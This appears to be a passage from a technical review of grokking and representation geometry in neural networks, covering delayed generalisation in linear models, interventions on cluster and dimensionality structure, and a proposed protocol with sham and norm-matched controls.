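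### Late generalisation without new features

Grokking, a delayed jump in test accuracy, does not by itself show that a network has reorganised its representations. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) reports the same jump in a model that has no representations to reorganise. The model multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds the results, and it learns to copy another model of the same form.

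Training lowers the error on the training examples directly and the error on new inputs only as a side effect. Let λ be the number of input coordinates divided by the number of training examples. If λ is below 1, then late in training

loss on new inputs ≈ training loss / (1 − √λ)².

With one coordinate for every ten examples, the loss on new inputs is about twice the training loss. With nine for every ten, it is about 380 times the training loss, so the loss on new inputs takes much longer to reach any given level.

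The apparent suddenness comes from the scoring. Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. With normally distributed errors, the accuracy for a loss *L* is erf(√(ε/(2*L*))), where erf is the error function from statistics. A loss of 100ε gives an accuracy of 8%, 10ε gives 25%, ε gives 68% and 0.1ε gives more than 99%. The loss can fall smoothly through all these values while the accuracy stays low and then rises sharply, without anything special happening in the model at that point.

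Plotting the held-out loss next to the accuracy exposes this artefact. But other simple models have delays that a different plot wouldn't remove. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) study linear regression on a fixed set of features, trained with weight decay. They prove that the loss on new inputs can stay high long after the training loss has become small, and then fall close to zero. Weakening the weight decay can make this delay arbitrarily long.

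In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) found a delay in accuracy itself, without using an error threshold. Their model separates two classes with a flat boundary. If one class has more points close to the boundary than the other, training pushes the boundary off centre. The offset shrinks as the weights grow, but the weights grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving the offset therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million.

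*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports that delayed generalisation also occurs in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting functions to data. A late rise in test accuracy alone is therefore not evidence that a model has switched from lookup to relational structure.

Defenders can reply that these models solve much easier problems. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, modular addition networks with frozen embeddings never generalised, so that task seems to require a change in the representations. The linear results show only that we can't infer such a change from the accuracy curve alone. They also suggest a useful control, training only a readout on the network's initial features to see whether it also generalises late.

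### What better measurement can repair

Ordinary neural networks can also improve while their weights barely change, which researchers call lazy training. Chou and colleagues varied a scale factor that moves an image classifier between lazy training and rich training, where the features change substantially. Test accuracy rose in both. The increase in capacity (how easily the clouds of activations for different classes can be separated) tracked the degree of feature learning more closely than the usual measures did.

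This is a good reason to choose measures that reflect the task. Several of the failures above have similar remedies. A relation with little variance reappears once we ignore directions that the next layer doesn't read. Untrained networks and word counts provide baselines for inherited structure. Trying several groupings, as Zhou did, can reveal an organisation nobody expected. Repeating the measurement at later checkpoints helps with values that are still changing.

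But capacity has its own limit, because it also rises when a network flattens classes with arbitrary labels. No measure of the activations alone can solve the false-alarm problem. If two networks produce the same square for the same inputs, any formula applied to those vectors gives the same result, even though the networks differ in their later weights. The same problem arises in a trained network, where Ye and colleagues could read intermediate entities before the network could use them.

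Recording more layers may show which structure the network uses, but in a transformer the unused structure can persist alongside the used one up to the output. Measuring at the output itself only gives another record of the network's behaviour.

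## Changing the geometry to test whether it matters

Since measuring the square can't show whether a network uses it, a researcher has to change the square and see whether the answers change.

Curves over checkpoints can't replace this test. As a network learns, its weights, confidence, representations and held-out accuracy all change over the same period, so any two of them will correlate, even if neither causes the other and both depend on something else, such as weight decay.

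The weight norm can correlate strongly with generalisation without being a threshold that the network has to reach. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, recorded the norm at which small networks generalised on addition modulo 59. It was always between 54.8 and 56.4, whether the network trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs. They then held the norm at a chosen value by rescaling the weights after every step, and the networks generalised at each value they tried near that range.

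The norm did affect the timing, however. The time to generalise grew in proportion to exp(7.5ρ), where ρ is the norm divided by its usual value at grokking, so a norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time. The norm therefore matters, but its role is different from the one inferred from the correlation. Researchers could make the same mistake with an effective rank or cosine gap that recurs at every accuracy jump.

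### Altering a trained network

One kind of intervention changes the activations of a trained network and records its answers. An example is patching a vector from one question into another, and a closely related method resets a late layer to earlier weights. Since the network isn't trained any further, learning speed can't explain the result. The test shows whether the network uses the altered activations at that checkpoint, but not whether it needed them to learn.

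A drop in accuracy doesn't show that the geometry matters, because later layers depend on exact coordinates as well as distances and angles. For example, rotating the four-item square by 90° while keeping the readout weights at (1, 0) makes two of the four answers wrong but leaves the effective rank, the parallelism score and the cosine gap unchanged.

The alteration can also produce activations that the network never computes on its own. On the twelve-hour clock, a straight line from 1 to 7 passes through the centre, which represents no number, whereas the route around the circle passes through 4. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) found that moving activations along their natural curve gave outputs close to a model's normal behaviour. Moving them in a straight line gave unnatural outputs, which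 are weak evidence of how the model normally works.

A third problem is that an alteration may destroy information along with the geometry. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) added noise to image classifiers, and accuracy fell as the participation ratio rose (correlation −0.94). But across 52 unaltered classifiers, a higher ratio in the last layer went with higher accuracy (correlation 0.75 after allowing for model size). Noise makes inputs harder to tell apart, which is enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

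Yadav concludes that the relationship is causal both ways, citing a second test that removed the weakest directions and kept 95% of the variance. Accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points on average. The network could therefore do without those directions, but the test doesn't show that lower dimensionality improved it.

### Steering the geometry during training

The other kind of intervention adds a term to the training loss that favours or penalises a particular geometry. It can show whether imposing that geometry changes whether or when a network generalises. But the extra term may also change the weight norm, make the network fit the training set more slowly, or give it information that ordinary training doesn't supply.

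In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a term of this kind to break up the local clusters of each class in the last hidden layer. Training accuracy stayed near 100% while test accuracy fell towards chance. They conclude that class geometry is a cause of generalisation. But as with clustering measures, changing the activations just before the readout is close to changing the answers themselves.

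### True, related and random groups

Howe's study of addition modulo 97 has the most thorough controls. As described earlier, it adds a term that pulls together the representations of number pairs in the same group. For each training pair, Howe takes the vector at the equals sign, projects it to 64 dimensions and scales it to length 1. If **z** is the result and **z**′ belongs to another pair in the same group, the term is the average of

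−ln [exp(**z**·**z**′/0.1) / Σ exp(**z**·**z**″/0.1)],

where the sum runs over all other training pairs. It falls as the members of a group become more similar to each other than to the rest. Howe multiplied it by a strength of 0.1, 0.3 or 1 and trained each network for up to 50,000 epochs.

| Condition | Runs that generalised | Median epoch | Fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 19,950 | 5,500 |
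| Groups by sum, strength 0.1 | 8 of 10 | 28,725 | 5,100 |
| Groups by sum, strength 0.3 | 6 of 10 | 33,325 | 2,850 |
| Groups by sum, strength 1 | 8 of 10 | 24,400 | 2,000 |
| Groups by difference | 14 of 15 | 25,200 | 12,950 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | Over 50,000 | None |
| Ordinary training, matched norm | 0 of 15 | Over 50,000 | None |

With the true groups, 22 of 30 runs generalised, compared with none of the 20 runs with random groups. All ten ordinary runs also generalised, so the comparison shows that an unsuitable structure can block generalisation but does not show that the right one makes it possible. The true groups did not reliably speed up generalisation either. At strength 1, six of ten runs were faster than the ordinary run with the same seed, which could easily be chance.

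The cosine gap is measured on held-out pairs grouped by their correct sums. It rose thousands of epochs before accuracy did when the extra term used the true groups, but stayed near zero until late in training when the term used random groups. No clusters formed in the norm-matched runs. The early rise partly confirms that the treatment worked, because the extra term rewards the same clusters among training pairs.

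Howe also reports that in all 51 runs that generalised, including ordinary ones, the cosine gap or the Fourier concentration had passed a set threshold before accuracy reached 95%. The threshold for the gap was only 0.05, so accuracy may already have been rising when the gap passed it.

Grouping by sum also raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. Ordinary networks with the same norms became almost certain of their answers and stopped improving on new pairs. The extra term kept confidence at about 0.6 to 0.7, which may have helped for reasons unrelated to structure. But random groups had the same effect on confidence, and those runs still failed.

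### Which groups help, and when

Random groups can only be memorised, so they give the network a second, harder task. They also delayed fitting of the training set until about epoch 10,000 to 15,000. To separate learnability from structure, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) groups pairs by the tens digits of both numbers, so 12 + 35 and 17 + 31 belong together. This rule is easy to learn, but only one of 15 runs generalised.

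Howe's explanation is that the network can use the same waves it uses for addition to build groups based on sums or differences, whereas groups based on tens digits need different features. Some of the failed runs had substantial test accuracy by the end, so the wrong groups may delay generalisation rather than prevent it.

The follow-up study also corrects a claim about speed. In the original study, holding the norm at 45 while grouping by sum made networks generalise a median of 8.6 times faster than their ordinary counterparts. Howe later found that ordinary training at that norm was just as fast, so the speed came from the norm. The grouping term instead made the networks less sensitive to the norm. With three seeds at each value, raising the norm by 10 slowed ordinary training at least 31-fold but training with the term only 1.22-fold.

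Two further experiments give better evidence that structure can speed up learning. One grouped only mirrored pairs, such as 5 + 9 and 9 + 5. All 15 runs generalised, a median of 2.7 times faster than ordinary training. This grouping uses none of the answers, although it builds in the fact that order doesn't matter. The other experiment grouped pairs by sum for the first 2,000 epochs and then removed the term. All ten runs generalised, again with a median speedup of 2.7, compared with 2.1 when the same treatment ran from epoch 2,000 to 4,000. The effect of early structure therefore outlasted the term, though the difference between the two periods is modest.

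Stronger clusters don't always improve accuracy much. On artificial grammars that networks learned without a delay, the grouping term roughly doubled the clustering by grammatical number, but median peak accuracy rose only from 0.90 to 0.95. Accuracy then declined with further training, with or without the term.

### Penalising extra dimensions

*How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) changes dimensionality without specifying any groups. The method ranks the variances along each hidden layer's principal directions and adds all but the largest few to the loss, where a target sets how many are left out. With variances of 10, 5, 1 and 1 and a target of 2, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. The penalty usually starts at step 2,000 in feed-forward networks and step 1,000 in transformers, so that the network can fit its training set first.

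Kazanskii also tracked the average distance from each representation to its ten nearest neighbours, after scaling all vectors to length 1. This distance fell sharply when the penalty began, but the penalty doesn't control it directly. The table gives the mean step, in thousands, at which networks generalised for the best settings.

| Network and task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
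| Feed-forward, addition | 362.1 | 6.9 |
| Feed-forward, division | 330.9 | 8.4 |
| Feed-forward, permutations | 300.2 | 12.8 |
| Transformer, addition | 66.4 | 33.0 |
| Transformer, division | 89.4 | 48.7 |
| Transformer, permutations | 72.6 | 48.9 |

The 52-fold improvement on feed-forward addition overstates the penalty's benefit. Kazanskii had no separate validation set and chose the best settings using the same test pairs as the final result. The baseline also had weak weight decay. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 reduced the mean to 27,200 steps without any geometric term, which cuts the penalty's advantage to about fourfold. That estimate is rough because the standard deviation with stronger weight decay was 43,900 steps.

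The results also don't show that low dimensionality is the cause. On feed-forward addition, a target of 64 directions, half the layer's 128, worked as well as a target of 16, while targets of 8 or fewer gave slower and more variable results. In transformers, a target of 4 helped at a width of 32 but hurt performance at larger widths. At a width of 128, all five ordinary runs generalised, but only one of the five runs with the penalty did.

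The penalty can fall even if dimensionality stays the same. If a network halves all its activations, the variances in the example become 2.5, 1.25, 0.25 and 0.25. The penalty drops from 2 to 0.5, but the participation ratio stays at 2.28. LayerNorm limits this shrinking, but the study has no norm-matched control or sham penalty to rule out such side effects. A suitable sham would penalise the same amount of variance in randomly chosen directions.

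### Training language models towards parallel codes

Zeng and Wang tried to impose parallel codes on language models in their task with hidden reversals. The task has eight conditions, made from two contexts, two responses and two outcomes. Changing one variable, such as the context, gives four shifts in the activations, one for each setting of the other two variables. For each variable, the training loss penalises the angles between its four shifts. Zeng and Wang trained the models on this loss alone, without predicting any text, and updated only small added sets of weights.

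The share of sessions in which a model reversed its answers immediately rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Accuracy on the first word that tested for this after a reversal rose from 0.45 to 0.63, where chance is 0.5. Zeng and Wang also applied the loss to different parts of the models and measured the gain in accuracy on that first word.

| Layers with the loss | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
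| Lower third | 0.048 | 0.015 to 0.083 |
| Middle third | 0.166 | 0.118 to 0.223 |
| Higher third | 0.206 | 0.146 to 0.272 |
| All layers | 0.178 | 0.120 to 0.249 |

The gain for the lower layers was not significant after correction for the four comparisons. Training those layers raised their parallelism score for context from 0.14 to 0.28 but produced no systematic change in the higher layers. Training the higher layers raised the score there to about 0.87. Behaviour improved most under the training that produced the strongest context geometry.

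The main weakness is that the loss sorts the training examples by the true context and the correct response, although the model is supposed to infer the hidden context from its mistakes. The models may have improved because they learned to identify the context, or to separate "left" from "right" more clearly, and not because the shifts became parallel. The small gain in the lower layers suggests that these labels don't help at every depth, but those layers may have too little information about the context to use them.

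Zeng and Wang do not report a training run with shuffled labels, which would be the natural sham control. A second useful control would train the models to make the context readable without rewarding parallel shifts. Ordinary training on sequences from the task had a larger effect than the geometric loss, raising the share of sessions with immediate reversals to 76.1%. It also made the context code more parallel, though it was not designed to do so.

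### A minimal protocol

For a small network on modular addition, a fair test could work as follows:

1. **Choose the target measure.** Specify the measure, layer and token position in advance, for example the cosine gap by sum at the equals sign. State the prediction too: if the gap rises earlier, held-out accuracy should reach 95% earlier.
2. **Prepare matched runs.** From the same starting weights and data, train an ordinary network, one with the geometric term, one with a sham term and one norm-matched network without any extra term.
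3. **Make the sham equal in size.** Use the same formula with groups that are learnable but wrong for the task. At each step, rescale the sham's gradient to the length of the real term's gradient in the paired run.
4. **Check the treatment.** Confirm that the target measure rose with the real term and not with the sham. Compare the weight norms, the confidence of the answers and the time taken to fit the training set.
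5. **Remove the term.** Stop both treatments at the same early epoch and continue with ordinary training.
6. **Test on untouched combinations.** Choose the strength of the term on a validation set, then measure accuracy once on separate test pairs whose mirror images are also absent from training.
7. **Use at least ten shared seeds.** Keep runs that never generalise in the analysis.

Step 3 is necessary because the same coefficient can affect the weights by different amounts. A network can satisfy an easy grouping quickly, after which the gradient shrinks, while an impossible grouping keeps producing gradients that change the weights. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale gradients, so it is worth checking how far the activations moved.

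Removing the term can make a real effect disappear if training soon reverses the change. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then let training continue, the time to generalise changed by no more than about 15%. Experimenters should therefore also record the target measure after step 5.

The number of seeds needed can be worked out from a sign test, which counts how often the real term beats the sham on the same seed. With five seeds, even winning on all five gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.06. With ten seeds, nine wins give 0.02 and eight give 0.11. Howe's six wins out of ten against ordinary training give 0.75.

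| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Only the real term speeds up generalisation | The imposed geometry helps |
| The real term and the sham help equally | The effect isn't specific to the geometry |
| The measure rises early but generalisation comes no sooner | Counts against the geometry as the cause of the delay |
| The measure stays low but the network generalises on time | The measured geometry isn't necessary |
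| The measure doesn't respond to the real term | The experiment doesn't test the hypothesis |

The fourth result would be the most damaging, but the main protocol can't reliably produce it. That requires extra runs that hold the measure at its memorisation level, and control runs that constrain an irrelevant property equally strongly.

### Was the natural geometry doing the work?

If the real term succeeds and the sham fails, this shows that the imposed geometry can help a network generalise, but an ordinary network may generalise in a different way. For instance, grouping by mirrored pairs gives the network a fact that it may never represent in that form under ordinary training.

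If a treatment speeds up generalisation by making clusters form earlier, it should bring both events forward by about the same number of steps. Kazanskii's results do not show this. In the ordinary feed-forward networks that generalised, the dimensionality of the last hidden layer fell below half its initial value at step 19,100 on average, but generalisation came at step 283,400. With the penalty's target set to 16, the two events came at steps 3,900 and 6,900. The penalty therefore brought the fall in dimensionality forward by 15,200 steps and generalisation by 276,500.

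The natural lag is long partly because of a strict definition, which requires test accuracy to stay above 99.9% of training accuracy for 100 steps. Even so, halving the dimensionality was clearly not enough for the ordinary networks, so the penalty must have done more than make the halving happen earlier.

A researcher can also check whether the treated and ordinary networks reach the same solution. If they do, in modular addition both should place the numbers on circles, and removing the main frequencies should worsen both networks' performance. Howe compared each checkpoint's representations with the final ones from the same run, which shows when a network approaches its own solution but not whether that solution matches an ordinary network's.

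Preventing the geometry from forming in an otherwise ordinary run gives the most direct evidence of whether it matters. The earlier experiments with frozen embeddings did this, but freezing also leaves fewer weights to train, so it needs a control that freezes as many weights elsewhere in the network.

Even for Howe's task, it is unclear whether the geometry matters, because ordinary networks held at a weight norm of 45 generalise quickly without a structural term to impose it. The low norm might still work by helping the clusters form sooner. To test this, one could hold the norm at 45 and use a second term to keep the cosine gap low. If the networks still generalised quickly, the clusters could not be the reason for the speed.
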